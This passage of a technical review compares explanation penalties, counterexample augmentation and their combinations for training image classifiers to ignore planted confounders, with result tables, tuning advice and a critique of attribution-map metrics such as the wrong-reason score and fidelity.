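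The penalty did not reliably help on clean data either. It scored higher than ERM at some training set sizes and lower at others, and no difference was larger than the uncertainty in the averages. On photographs of two similar bird species, with 60 training images, the penalty scored 74.9% and ERM 68.4%, but individual models varied by about 18 points. With squares added to the bird photographs, the penalty scored 73.3% and ERM 69.8%.

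The fox and cat result conflicts with Decoy MNIST, where RRR removed almost the whole effect of a similar square. The two experiments differ in training set size (1,000 images for foxes and cats, 60,000 for Decoy MNIST), network and mask. A Decoy MNIST mask normally marks just the square, while Tao and Shokri's penalty covers everything outside a small part of the head, including other parts that could help identify the animal. Tao and Shokri's experiments do not separate the effects of these differences, so their result suggests that penalties may fail on small training sets but does not prove it.

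Tao and Shokri's own method trains an added layer to make the features of the full image resemble those of the marked region alone. With 1,000 confounded images, it reached 72.8%, about 12 points above both ERM and the penalty, so the masks did contain enough information to improve on both. The method changes the input to obtain target features, but does not train the network to classify the changed images.

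Counterexamples could supply the missing exceptions directly, but Tao and Shokri did not test them. Adding one copy of each drawing with the square in the opposite corner would make the square uninformative. But with only 50 drawings, the network would still have few different heads from which to learn the intended feature.

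## Whether combining penalties and augmentation helps

A developer with masks can combine the two approaches by adding an explanation penalty and a loss on changed images to the same classification loss. This is worth the extra work only if the combination outperforms the better of the two approaches alone. It does so by a wide margin in one experiment, and by a little or not at all in most others.

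### A decoy that fills half the image

On the standard Decoy MNIST, a penalty or a set of counterexamples is enough on its own, so Heo and colleagues built a harder version. The digit takes up one half of the image, and a decoy whose colour reveals the label takes up the other. The halves swap places at random, so a network can't solve the problem by ignoring one side. In each test image, the decoy matches a digit other than the one shown, so a network that used only the decoy would get every test image wrong, not just 90% of them.

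The table gives percent accuracy over three runs of a small fully connected network. The worst group is the digit with the lowest accuracy.

| Training | Average | Worst digit |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.1 ± 1.3 | 10.5 ± 5.4 |
| RRR | 72.5 ± 1.7 | 46.2 ± 1.1 |
| Avg-Ex (random noise on the decoy) | 29.5 ± 0.3 | 19.5 ± 1.4 |
| PGD-Ex (search for the worst change) | 67.6 ± 1.6 | 51.4 ± 0.3 |
| IBP-Ex (guaranteed bounds) | 68.1 ± 2.2 | 47.6 ± 2.0 |
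| PGD-Ex with RRR | 96.9 ± 0.3 | 95.8 ± 0.4 |
| IBP-Ex with RRR | 96.9 ± 0.2 | 95.0 ± 0.6 |

RRR alone misclassifies 27.5% of the test images and PGD-Ex alone 32.4%, but together they misclassify only 3.1%. That is lower than the 10.5% expected if each method removed its share of ERM's errors independently of the other.

The RRR figure is uncertain. The main table gives an average of 72.5%, but an appendix table of results at different settings lists RRR's best average as 64.1%, with 28.1% on the worst digit, and 72.5% appears nowhere in it. The main table gives exactly 64.1% and 28.1% for Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group training, so somebody probably copied a row to the wrong place. The pair scores higher whichever RRR figure is right. The highest average for any single method in either table is 74.6%, for PGD-Ex with a smaller limit κ on the change to each pixel, which is 22 points below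 the pair.

The same appendix shows that both parts are necessary. Average accuracy falls to 59.5% when κ is cut from 3 to 0.0001 with λ at 1, which leaves almost only the penalty. It is 75.5% when λ is cut to 0.0001 with κ at 3, which leaves almost only the search. Accuracy is stable only near the chosen values. With κ at 3, it is at least 95.6% for all tested values of λ from 0.1 to 1.5, but drops to 91.6% when λ is 5. With λ at 1, it is at least 93.8% for all tested values of κ from 1 to 5, but only 58.5% when κ is 0.1.

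None of these methods replaces one digit's decoy with another's. The masks would have allowed this, and it might have solved the task without a penalty. The experiment shows that a penalty can greatly improve training on perturbed images, but it doesn't test whether adding a penalty to decoy replacement would help.

### Why a flat gradient is not enough

Heo and colleagues attribute the gain to the two methods having different weaknesses. They study the penalty with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that starts from a probability distribution over functions and updates it to fit the data. A length scale θ controls how fast the functions can change, with longer length scales giving smoother functions. Two inputs that differ by 1 in a single feature have a correlation of e<sup>−1/(2θ²)</sup>, which is 0.14 for a length scale of 0.5 and 0.95 for a length scale of 3. In the model, 1/θ²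 follows a gamma distribution with mean α/β, so a small α/β also means smooth functions (this α is unrelated to the loss weight α).

The input has two features, of which only the first should matter. Theorem 1 assumes that the penalty has succeeded completely, so the gradient with respect to the second feature is zero at every training point. If that feature then changes by δ,

$$f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\;\ge\;\frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6+\delta x_1^2x_2^5\big)$$

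where Θ stands for something that grows at the same rate as the expression in brackets. The output can still move with the irrelevant feature, and the only way to limit the movement is to make α/β small. That smooths the function in every direction, including the one it should respond to.

Theorem 2 covers training on perturbed inputs:

$$\big|f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\big|\;\le\;2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}$$

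Here δ<sub>max</sub> is the largest distance from the training data, and *f*<sub>max</sub> is the largest output. The important factor is *C*, the greatest distance, measured along the irrelevant feature, from any possible input to one on which training achieved a low loss. Better perturbation training reduces *C*, which shrinks the bound without extra smoothing.

Theorem 1 is weaker than it looks. It describes how the leftover dependence scales with smoothness, but it doesn't prove that a penalty must fail. Multiplying every training target by −1 also reverses the fitted function and all its changes, so no positive lower bound can hold for both sets of targets. A second result, for two-layer ReLU networks, shows the practical limit of a penalty more directly. Even when the gradients are zero at the training points, the output can still change in proportion to the size of the perturbation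 times the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay reduces that sum, but the same weights also encode the useful feature.

### Why noise weakens over a large region

Proposition 1 concerns the opposite weakness. In the linear case described earlier, *D* irrelevant features all equal the target *y*, and training with Avg-Ex gives the one useful feature 10/(*D* + 10) of the total weight. This is because the best linear prediction weights each feature by the reciprocal of its noise variance, and that reciprocal is 1 for an irrelevant feature and 10 for the useful one. The table shows what the model predicts when every irrelevant feature switches from *y* to −*y*.

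| Irrelevant pixels | Weight on the useful feature | Prediction after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.82*y* |
| 16 | 0.38 | −0.23*y* |
| 392 | 0.025 | −0.95*y* |

With one irrelevant pixel, the switch barely affects the model's output, but with 392, half the pixels in an MNIST image, the output depends almost entirely on the decoy. Stronger noise helps, but even at a standard deviation of 2, the highest that Heo and colleagues tried, the useful weight would be only 0.09. Restoring it to 0.91 would take a standard deviation of about 20.

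The paper doesn't mention that this derivation makes Avg-Ex and a gradient penalty the same method in a linear regression with squared error, with σ² in the role of λ. Averaging the loss over noise of variance σ² has exactly the same effect as adding σ² times the sum of the squared weights on the noisy features, and that sum is the squared input gradient inside the mask. A penalty with λ at 1 would therefore fail just as badly on 392 pixels. The penalty's advantage is that a developer can raise λ to 1,000, which brings the useful weight to 0.96, whereas equivalent noise would need a standard deviation of about 32.

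The proposition therefore explains Avg-Ex's 29.5% well but is less relevant to PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex. A worst-case change moves all the decoy pixels together, so averaging over more pixels doesn't cancel it. The more likely problem for these two methods is that training can't solve the worst-case search well, which Heo and colleagues identify as a problem for large regions in general.

Gradient measurements on the training images fit this account. For each image, Heo and colleagues computed the size of the gradient on the decoy and its ratio to the gradient on the digit, then took the median over all images.

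| Training | Gradient on the decoy | Ratio of decoy to digit |
|---|---|---|
| RRR | 0.0023 | 0.26 |
| IBP-Ex | 6.7 | 0.05 |

RRR made the network almost insensitive to small changes in the decoy, but also in the digit. Dividing the first column by the second suggests a digit gradient of about 0.009 for RRR and 130 for IBP-Ex. The IBP-Ex network responds mostly to the digit but still has a large gradient on the decoy. Heo and colleagues report that both measures are low for the combination but give no figures. Scaling up a network's scores also increases its gradients, so the ratio is the more reliable column.

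### Other penalties in the same pair

If the explanation is right, other penalties should also improve PGD-Ex. Some do, as the next table shows for the half-image decoy. The last row uses a small vision transformer, where the penalty acts on attention maps. On this model, PGD-Ex alone scores 64.6% on average and 37.4% on the worst digit.

| Penalty | Average, alone (%) | Average, with PGD-Ex (%) | Worst digit, with PGD-Ex (%) |
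|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 72.5 | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| CDEP | 14.5 | 84.8 | 64.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 26.7 | 80.5 | 62.1 |
| Attention maps | 19.0 | 63.1 | 39.4 |

CDEP alone is no better than ERM, but adding it to PGD-Ex improves the score by 17 points. A penalty's score on its own can therefore be a poor predictor of how much it helps in combination. The attention penalty has no measurable benefit, since its changes of −1.5 and +2.0 points are smaller than the spread between runs. Penalizing an attention map may do little to reduce the network's sensitivity to the decoy.

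### Leaves and natural photographs

The gains are smaller on real photographs. One of Heo and colleagues' datasets shows plant leaves on a nutrient medium, which ordinary networks use as a cue. About half the leaves have a fungal leaf spot, and the two groups are healthy and diseased leaves. The masks mark everything outside the leaf. In the test images, the average training colour replaces the background.

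| Training | Average (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.3 ± 2.5 | 54.8 ± 1.3 |
| RRR | 72.4 ± 1.3 | 68.2 ± 1.4 |
| PGD-Ex | 79.8 ± 0.3 | 78.5 ± 0.3 |
| IBP-Ex | 76.6 ± 3.5 | 73.8 ± 1.7 |
| PGD-Ex with RRR | 79.4 ± 0.5 | 76.7 ± 2.8 |
| IBP-Ex with RRR | 81.7 ± 0.2 | 80.1 ± 0.3 |

On the leaf dataset, adding RRR raises IBP-Ex by 6.3 points on the worst group, about six standard errors. It lowers PGD-Ex by 1.8 points, about one standard error, so the drop could be chance. The paper states that the combined methods beat either method alone on all datasets, but its table doesn't support this for PGD-Ex on leaves. RRR alone may do poorly because, according to the attribution maps, its network uses only a small part of the leaf, while the IBP-Ex network uses a wider area with or without RRR.

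A second test fills the background with noise. At a standard deviation of 1, RRR scores 66.1% on the worst group and PGD-Ex with RRR scores 67.2%. At 30, the scores are 34.8% and 50.8%. The test doesn't include PGD-Ex on its own, so the advantage under heavy noise may not depend on the combination.

The other dataset is a subset of Salient ImageNet, a collection of natural photographs with masks for regions that people judged irrelevant to the class. The subset has about 600 images in six classes, including gorillas, dragonflies and wolves. Heo and colleagues started from a pretrained ResNet-18 and measured accuracy with and without noise in the irrelevant regions. Relative core sensitivity compares accuracy under noise in the irrelevant region with accuracy under noise everywhere else. Its maximum is 100, and accuracies of 90% and 70%, respectively, give a score of 50.

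| Training | Accuracy with noise (%) | Accuracy without noise (%) | Relative core sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.5 | 96.4 | 47.9 |
| RRR | 82.2 | 88.3 | 52.5 |
| PGD-Ex | 90.2 | 93.8 | 58.7 |
| PGD-Ex with RRR | 93.8 | 94.6 | 65.0 |

Noise lowers ERM's score by 8.9 points, PGD-Ex's by 3.6 and the combination's by only 0.8. The test set has about 150 images, so one image changes the score by roughly 0.7 points, and the paper reports no spread. Noise in the masked region also resembles the changes that PGD-Ex uses in training, so this test favours PGD-Ex over RRR. The test doesn't measure how the networks would do on, for example, a gorilla in an unfamiliar setting.

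Combining the two methods also takes longer to train. On the skin-lesion images, PGD-Ex with RRR had the highest average worst-group accuracy but took 7.0 times as long to train as ERM, compared with 4.9 times for PGD-Ex alone. IBP-Ex with RRR took 3.5 times as long as ERM.

### Small squares leave little to gain

*One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023) combines ordinary counterexamples with each of five loss-based methods on the standard Decoy MNIST and Decoy Fashion-MNIST. It uses the same small convolutional network as the 2022 comparison and averages results over five runs. Counterexamples alone score 98.9% on Decoy MNIST and 87.7% on Decoy Fashion-MNIST.

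| Method | Digits, alone (%) | Digits, with counterexamples (%) | Clothes, alone (%) | Clothes, with counterexamples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 98.8 | 98.8 | 89.4 | 89.3 |
| RBR | 99.1 | 99.1 | 87.6 | 85.2 |
| RRR-G | 97.4 | 96.7 | 78.6 | 86.4 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 98.4 | 76.7 | 86.1 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 97.4 | 58.2 | 87.3 |

None of the ten combinations beats the better of its two parts. RRR had no room to improve, since it already matches a network trained without squares. RRR-G, CDEP and HINT could have improved on clothes, but combining each with counterexamples scores slightly below using counterexamples alone, so adding the loss term didn't help. The paper gives no spread for the pairs' accuracy, and gaps of about a point could be chance.

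The pairs don't consistently improve attribution maps either. Friedrich and colleagues measured how much of the square the maps marked as important and found a clear improvement for RRR-G with counterexamples but not for RRR with counterexamples.

### Four terms at once

Whether gains add up is also a question for the larger set of four terms that *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) introduced and Dembinsky and colleagues later tested on garments. Two of the terms, sufficiency and uncertainty, change the input, and the other two, invariance and alignment, constrain the attribution map. In *VisFIS*, the network answered questions about pictures using a list of detected objects instead of pixels. The table gives accuracy on computer-generated scenes, where the test set has a different mix of question types from the training set.

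| Added terms | Accuracy (%) | Gain over ERM |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 36.8 | |
| Uncertainty | 38.3 | 1.5 |
| Invariance | 38.9 | 2.1 |
| Sufficiency | 40.9 | 4.1 |
| Alignment | 41.6 | 4.8 |
| Sufficiency and alignment | 41.6 | 4.8 |
| All four | 43.8 | 7.0 |

All four terms together beat any one of them, but their combined gain is 7.0 points, while their separate gains add up to 12.5. Pairing the best changed-input term with the best attribution term gains no more than alignment alone. The terms seem to correct many of the same errors. The masks mattered, because all four terms with random masks scored 33.3%, below ERM.

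Whether augmentation helps a penalty can depend on what replaces the irrelevant objects. On the same scenes, a gradient penalty alone scored 37.5%. Adding inputs with shuffled irrelevant features, as in Chang and colleagues' method, lowered this to 35.4%, while adding Gaussian noise raised it to 38.3%. On a dataset of natural images, Ying and colleagues found that shuffling cut accuracy from 28.7% to 18.0%.

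Dembinsky and colleagues did not find the same benefit from combining the four terms on images of garments with planted confounders. The combination improved accuracy in some settings with coloured patches, but it often gained less than the best single term. It also tended to lose more accuracy than the single terms did on images that follow the training pattern. They conclude that the terms interfere with each other.

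They chose each term's weight separately and then combined all four terms in one loss without searching over the weights jointly, which they acknowledge may understate what the combination can do. This could matter a great deal because, if all four weights were 1, the ordinary classification loss would be only one of five equally weighted terms. The uncertainty term rarely helped by itself, but the combination always included it because the smallest weight in the grid was 0.05.

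However, Ying and colleagues also tuned the weights one at a time, and their combination still came out ahead, so the missing search is not a full explanation. Another difference is that alignment was the strongest single term in question answering, while on garments neither attribution term gained more than 1.6 points on average, which is too little for a combination to benefit much from them.

Accuracy may also not capture the full effect. When Dembinsky and colleagues showed the networks only the confounder, the combined training often reduced their ability to guess the label, for both patches and backgrounds. But a network can stop using the shortcut without getting better at recognizing the garment, and the combined training did not always give the highest accuracy on images with random confounders.

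### CAIPI with RRR on photographs of people

Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (February 2026) directly tested CAIPI, RRR and a hybrid of the two in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*. They used 1,830 photographs of single people, half labelled male and half female, with masks marking everything outside the person. In each round, the program picks five images, makes one, three or five copies of each with altered background colours, and adds the copies to the training set. The hybrid then trains on the enlarged set with the RRR loss.

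The table compares the most accurate setting of each method. Its last column is the share of total attribution that falls on the background.

| Training | Settings tried | Best accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy over settings (%) | Background share at best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | 74.6 | 74.6 | 0.74 |
| CAIPI | 6 | 75.4 | 70.3 | 0.70 |
| RRR | 4 | 72.4 | 70.4 | 0.64 |
| Hybrid | 12 | 74.9 | 69.7 | 0.54 |

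The best hybrid has a much lower background share than ERM at about the same accuracy. CAIPI's lowest share was 0.58, at only 66.1% accuracy. This is the best evidence for the hybrid, but it comes from the most favourable of twelve settings, and the three methods perform equally well on average.

Whether the hybrid outperformed CAIPI depended on which images the program picked. When it picked images that the network classified correctly and confidently, the hybrid averaged 72.7% and CAIPI 67.8%. When it picked images the network was uncertain about, the hybrid averaged 66.7% and CAIPI 72.9%.

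The differences in accuracy are also small given the size of the test set. The paper reports 257 test images, but the ERM score and all six CAIPI scores are exact multiples of 1/118, which suggests that the test set had 118. CAIPI's lead over ERM would be one image out of 118, or about two out of 257.

Satriani and colleagues drew the test images from the same pool as the training images, so a network could still gain test accuracy by using a stereotyped background. The masks also treat clothing as part of the person, and neither method discourages a network from using it. The study therefore shows that a hybrid can move attribution off the background, but not whether it makes a classifier more accurate once the background is uninformative.

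### Letting the explanation choose the region

Explanations and augmentation can also work together without a penalty. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) uses an attribution method to find the regions whose removal pushes a prediction towards a competing class. It weakens those regions with a mixture of blur, low-frequency content and average colour, then trains the network on the altered images with their original labels. A network that recognises swans only by the head then has to learn the neck and wings too.

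With a CLIP image encoder on 100 ImageNet classes, this raised accuracy from 89.5% to 92.7%, and from 60.9% to 68.0% on artistic renditions of objects. The attribution method affected accuracy. Choosing regions with a counterfactual version of Grad-CAM gave 89.1%, slightly below ordinary training, while the paper's own region search gave 91.1% without the mixed filling.

The method needs no masks, but it has no information about which cues are confounders. It would weaken whichever cue the network relied on, whether a corner square or the strokes of a digit. It also discards altered images that the network no longer classifies correctly, which are the ones that could correct a network that depends completely on a confounder. Chen and colleagues did not test the method on planted confounders.

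### When a second method is worth adding

The largest gain came where each method alone misclassified more than a quarter of the images and the two failed in different ways. RRR suppressed the digit along with the decoy, while IBP-Ex kept the digit but did not fully remove the decoy. A second method adds work but cannot raise accuracy where the first already reaches the maximum, as RRR does on small squares. The gains overlap where both methods correct the same errors, as sufficiency and alignment seem to in question answering.

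The size of the confounder probably affects whether combining the methods helps, because a large region makes perturbation training harder. But no experiment varies size alone. The half-image decoy also differs from the standard square in position and colour, and it was tested with a different network. The leaf images are a partial counterexample, since their background is large and PGD-Ex did at least as well without RRR as with it.

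A sensible first step is to train each method alone and test both on images where the confounder is uninformative. If both perform poorly, the two gradient measures can show whether they fail differently. When adding a penalty to perturbation training, a λ near 1 is a reasonable starting value, since Heo and colleagues used it for IBP-Ex with RRR on every dataset.

For large confounders, there is little evidence on combining a penalty with background replacement, the form of augmentation that did best on Waterbirds. In the closest result, Chang and colleagues added a penalty to augmentation with two kinds of changed image, which raised accuracy on mismatched backgrounds from 89.6% to 90.6%.

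## Tuning a comparison and checking what the trained model uses

Heo and colleagues could keep λ at 1 for IBP-Ex with RRR on every dataset, but the best λ for a penalty used alone varies greatly. The table lists the values that Friedrich and colleagues chose for one small network on two very similar datasets.

| Dataset | RRR | RRR-G | RBR | CDEP | HINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 10 | 1 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
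| Decoy Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 1 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1 |

The strength of the penalty depends on the scale of the explanation loss as well as on λ. RBR and CDEP needed high values of λ because their explanation losses were small when λ was 1. Storing pixels on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 makes every input gradient 255 times smaller and RRR's penalty about 65,000 times smaller, so λ has to be about 65,000 times larger to have the same effect. A developer who copies λ from a paper should therefore check the scale of the loss first.

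### How many attempts each method gets

Friedrich and colleagues chose the weight λ for each penalty by accuracy on the test images, from a range spanning eight powers of ten, but used a single setting for counterexamples. If they tried one value per power of ten, they tested nine values for each penalty.

Some of the benefit of trying nine settings is luck. If all nine are equally good, the best score overstates that setting's true performance by about 1.5 standard errors on average. At the spreads reported for Decoy Fashion-MNIST, that is 0.3 points for RRR and 2.3 points for CDEP, so luck in the search can't explain RRR's 1.7-point lead over counterexamples. But the search also finds settings that really are better, and counterexamples had no equivalent search over the number of copies.

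Dembinsky and colleagues treated the two families more evenly by trying the same five values of λ for every method. Their main text says they report results for the value with the highest accuracy on the random test set, but an appendix says they tuned λ on validation images. If the main text is right, all the gains are slightly too high, because the best of five attempts would usually show a small gain even for a useless method. This matters most for the attribution methods, whose average gain was at most 1.6 points.

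Heo and colleagues chose settings using validation images. They tried up to 16 combinations of λ and weight decay for RRR and five noise levels for Avg-Ex. For IBP-Ex, they usually took the largest κ at which training converged. More tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the perturbation methods' lead on skin lesions and leaves.

Perturbation methods can also be sensitive to their settings. On the half-image decoy, PGD-Ex averaged 74.6% with κ at 2 and 57.0% with κ at 5. RRR averaged 64.1% with λ at 10 and 39.2% with λ at 5. The validation images for that dataset had mismatched decoys, like the test images, and a developer with a real confounder may have no comparable images for tuning.

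Work on group accuracy also often relies on group labels to select models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects every method's final model by worst-group accuracy, even for methods that need no group labels in training. All methods get the same advantage, so the ranking can still be fair, but a developer without group labels should expect lower accuracy than the paper reports.

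### Choosing λ without unconfounded images

If the validation images follow the training pattern, the network that uses the confounder most may get the highest validation score. Viviano and colleagues showed this on their chest X-rays by giving the training and validation images the same 90% pattern and reversing it in the test images. They set λ to 1 because such validation images can't show which λ is best. The table gives average AUC over five runs.

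| Training | Heart, validation | Heart, test | Pneumonia, validation | Pneumonia, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| RRR | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| GradMask | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Shuffled surroundings | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

On both tasks, training with shuffled surroundings had the lowest validation score and the highest test score. A developer who relied on validation would have discarded it. Tuning λ on the same validation images would tend to give values near zero, because on those images a penalty removes a useful cue without any benefit.

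Suitable validation images don't guarantee a good λ either. In the main X-ray experiments, where the validation images did reverse the pattern, the search still picked 0.0001 for RRR on both confounded tasks, the lowest value available. The penalty may have had almost no effect at that setting, so RRR's poor results are weak evidence against a well-tuned penalty. However, RRR did no better with λ at 1. Viviano and colleagues found that penalties on attribution maps were generally more sensitive to their settings than the alternatives.

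A developer who has masks but no unconfounded images has several options:

- **Balance the two losses.** The rule from Ross and colleagues, to make the two loss terms similar in size, needs no validation images. In their test, accuracy was highest at that point, and being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference. With λ far too high, the network did no better than guessing.
- **Edit held-out images.** The masks that mark the confounder for training can also be used to replace it in validation images. The replacement should look different from the one in the counterexamples, or the test will favour augmentation. The masks also have to cover the whole confounder.
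- **Collect images elsewhere.** Viviano and colleagues recommend validation data from a different environment, such as another hospital. The developer doesn't need to know exactly what differs.
- **Use the exceptions.** If some held-out images break the pattern, accuracy on those is informative, provided there are enough of them.

Validation sets often contain too few exceptions to the confound. Delzer and Bender, whose smallest groups had two validation images each, conclude that so few exceptions make model selection unreliable. If one setting classifies 80% of exceptions correctly and another 60%, the worse setting will score at least as well as the better one 54% of the time on two images. Reducing the standard error of a group's accuracy to five percentage points takes about 75 images.

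Counterexamples with a replaced region depend less on validation because a developer can choose the number of copies by calculating how often the confounder will still match the label. This calculation requires no unconfounded images.

### Instability and running time

In Friedrich and colleagues' experiments, training occasionally collapsed to random guessing, most often with RBR, HINT and CDEP. RRR was the most stable method over the range of λ. To prevent collapses, the researchers capped the explanation loss at a fixed maximum, mainly for RBR and RRR-G. Because the loss is flat above a plain cap, a batch that exceeds it trains the network on classification alone, even though the high explanation loss may mean the network is relying heavily on the confounder.

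The next table gives their training times for 50 epochs on one graphics processor, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Digits (seconds) | Clothes (seconds) | Multiple of ERM, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96 | 95 | 1.0 |
| Counterexamples, one copy | 178 | 179 | 1.9 |
| HINT | 286 | 341 | 3.0 |
| RRR-G | 291 | 284 | 3.0 |
| CDEP | 451 | 445 | 4.7 |
| RRR | 492 | 489 | 5.1 |
| RBR | 1,009 | 1,205 | 10.5 |

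Tuning widens these gaps. Trying nine values of λ with RRR takes about 74 minutes per random starting point, while trying one, three and five copies per image would take about 18 minutes at the same rate.

These multiples depend on the network and the code. In Heo and colleagues' experiments on skin lesions, RRR took 2.3 times as long as ERM, less than half the multiple in the table. They describe IBP-Ex as ten times faster than PGD-Ex, but by their multiples of 2.2 and 4.9 it is only about 2.2 times faster.

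These times don't include making the masks or the new images. Filling a corner square with random values takes almost no time, but generating thousands of backgrounds with a diffusion model could take longer than training the classifier.

### The wrong-reason score

Accuracy on unconfounded images doesn't show which pixels a network uses, so many comparisons also grade its attribution maps. Friedrich and colleagues introduced the wrong-reason score for this:

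$$\mathrm{WR}(X,M)=\frac{\sum_d b_\alpha\big(\mathrm{norm}^{+}(\text{expl}_\theta(X))\big)_d\,M_d}{\sum_d M_d}$$

Here norm<sup>+</sup> sets negative attributions to zero and scales the rest to between 0 and 1. The function *b*<sub>α</sub> then sets every value above the threshold α to 1 and all others to 0, where α is the average pixel value over all the test maps. The score is the share of masked pixels set to 1. If 4 of the 16 pixels in a corner square exceed the threshold, the score is 25%.

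Because the score counts pixels, it can miss large changes in importance. If α is 0.2 and every pixel in the square drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the score stays at 100%.

The table gives average scores in percent, with Decoy MNIST before the slash and Decoy Fashion-MNIST after it. Lower is better.

| Training | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 23.1 / 25.0 | 38.7 / 34.8 | 59.8 / 57.6 |
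| RRR | 0.0 / 0.0 | 13.3 / 24.2 | 32.1 / 27.4 |
| RRR-G | 11.9 / 2.1 | 1.5 / 4.6 | 33.3 / 38.1 |
| RBR | 2.0 / 6.0 | 15.2 / 16.0 | 37.7 / 34.9 |
| CDEP | 15.0 / 15.9 | 27.8 / 39.1 | 37.9 / 40.2 |
| HINT | 11.9 / 29.4 | 46.8 / 27.8 | 53.8 / 51.4 |
| Counterexamples | 7.3 / 8.1 | 14.7 / 24.4 | 36.9 / 31.1 |

RRR has the lowest score on input gradients and RRR-G has the lowest on Grad-CAM, but these are the maps they train on. LIME gives a fairer comparison because no method trains on it. On Decoy MNIST, RRR lowers the score relative to ERM by 100% on input gradients but by only 46% on LIME, while counterexamples lower it by 68% and 38%, respectively. Most of RRR's apparent advantage over counterexamples therefore disappears on LIME, which is consistent with their nearly identical accuracy on digits.

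The pattern has an exception on skin lesions, where RRR-G scored 11.9% on input gradients and RRR 16.6%, though RRR's spread was 8.7 points.

The maps are still informative. Training on counterexamples doesn't use any map, but it lowers the scores on all three explainers, as expected if the network has stopped using most of the square.

But a method with a worse explanation score can still be more accurate. HINT trains on Grad-CAM maps, yet on digits its Grad-CAM score is worse than ERM's even though its accuracy is far higher. On clothes, RRR-G has lower scores than counterexamples on both input gradients and Grad-CAM, but its accuracy is nine points lower.

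RRR's 32.1% on LIME is also hard to interpret, because the network classifies digits as well as one trained without squares. Some of the 32.1% may be noise from LIME itself. The LIME score of a network trained without squares would show how much, but Friedrich and colleagues don't report it. Conversely, in one of their examples, the ERM network's Grad-CAM map didn't highlight the square at all, although the network's test accuracy showed that it relied on squares.

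### Maps that match the mask

A map is plausible if it agrees with what a person would mark. Dembinsky and colleagues measure this mainly by importance mass, the share of all attribution that falls on the garment. They compute it for the input gradient and five other explainers.

The attribution penalties, invariance and alignment, improved importance mass the most, by up to 14 points on average. This is expected because the invariance penalty is the share of attribution outside the garment, which equals one minus the importance mass. The improvement also appeared with two other gradient-based explainers, but it was weaker and less consistent with LIME and two other explainers that alter the image and measure how the output changes.

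Foreground-only training improved the maps less but changed the network's behaviour more. To measure behaviour, Dembinsky and colleagues tested each network on images that contain only the garment and on images that contain only the confounder. Foreground preference is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\Phi=A_{\text{FG}}-A_{\text{SC}}$$

A network that is right on 60% of garment-only images and 90% of patch-only images has a preference of −30 points. With coloured patches, the ERM network's preference was negative at every confounder strength. With backgrounds and colour casts, it relied mostly on the garment at low strengths and increasingly on the confounder at high ones. Foreground-only training shifted the preference towards the garment most reliably, especially for patches and strongly correlated backgrounds.

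However, this test favours foreground-only training, much as importance mass favours the invariance penalty. The garment-only test images place the garment on the average background, just as the extra images in foreground-only training do. The lower accuracy of foreground-only training on confounder-only images and its gains on the random test set are more independent evidence, because its training data include neither kind of image.

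### Maps that match the network

A plausible map can still misrepresent the network. Fidelity is the degree to which a map identifies the pixels that actually affect the prediction. Dembinsky and colleagues measure it by erasing pixels in steps of 5%, once from the most important to the least and once in the opposite order. After each step *i*, they check whether the network still gives its original answer:

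$$\mathrm{DDS}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i-M_i),\qquad w_i=\Big(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3$$

*L<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the answer stays the same at step *i* when the least important pixels are erased first, and 0 otherwise. *M<sub>i</sub>* is defined the same way, but with the most important pixels erased first. If the map is faithful, the answer should change late in the first order and early in the second. The weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is largest for early steps. With 20 steps, it is 1 for the first and 0.17 for the tenth.

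Fidelity did not track accuracy or plausibility. The attribution penalties raised it in some settings, mainly for gradient-based maps. With background confounding at a strength of 0.95, foreground-only training improved the ResNet18's accuracy and foreground preference but lowered fidelity for all six explainers. With patch confounding at the same strength, combining all four terms improved accuracy, foreground preference and plausibility but lowered fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the combined training made the maps focus on the garment faster than it made the network rely on the garment.

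The size of the region a network relies on may also affect its fidelity score. If the network depends on a small patch and its map highlights that patch, the first step can erase it and change the answer, for a score of about 5.5. If the network depends on a garment that takes four steps to erase, an equally accurate map scores about 2.9. Fidelity can therefore fall just because a network switches from a small confounder to a larger object. High fidelity also isn't evidence that a network ignores the confounder, since an accurate map of a network that uses the patch scores well.

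### Better maps without better generalization

Viviano and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from X-rays. They used masks that mark the region the network should use. For each image, they selected as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the mask contains, then calculated intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the selected pixels and the mask divided by the total area they cover. If half of the selected pixels fall inside the mask, the IoU is one third.

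They also tested ActDiff, which penalizes the difference between the network's internal features for an image and for a copy with shuffled surroundings. The table gives the results for a confounder strength of 0.9, using input-gradient maps.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, IoU | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled surroundings | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
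| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

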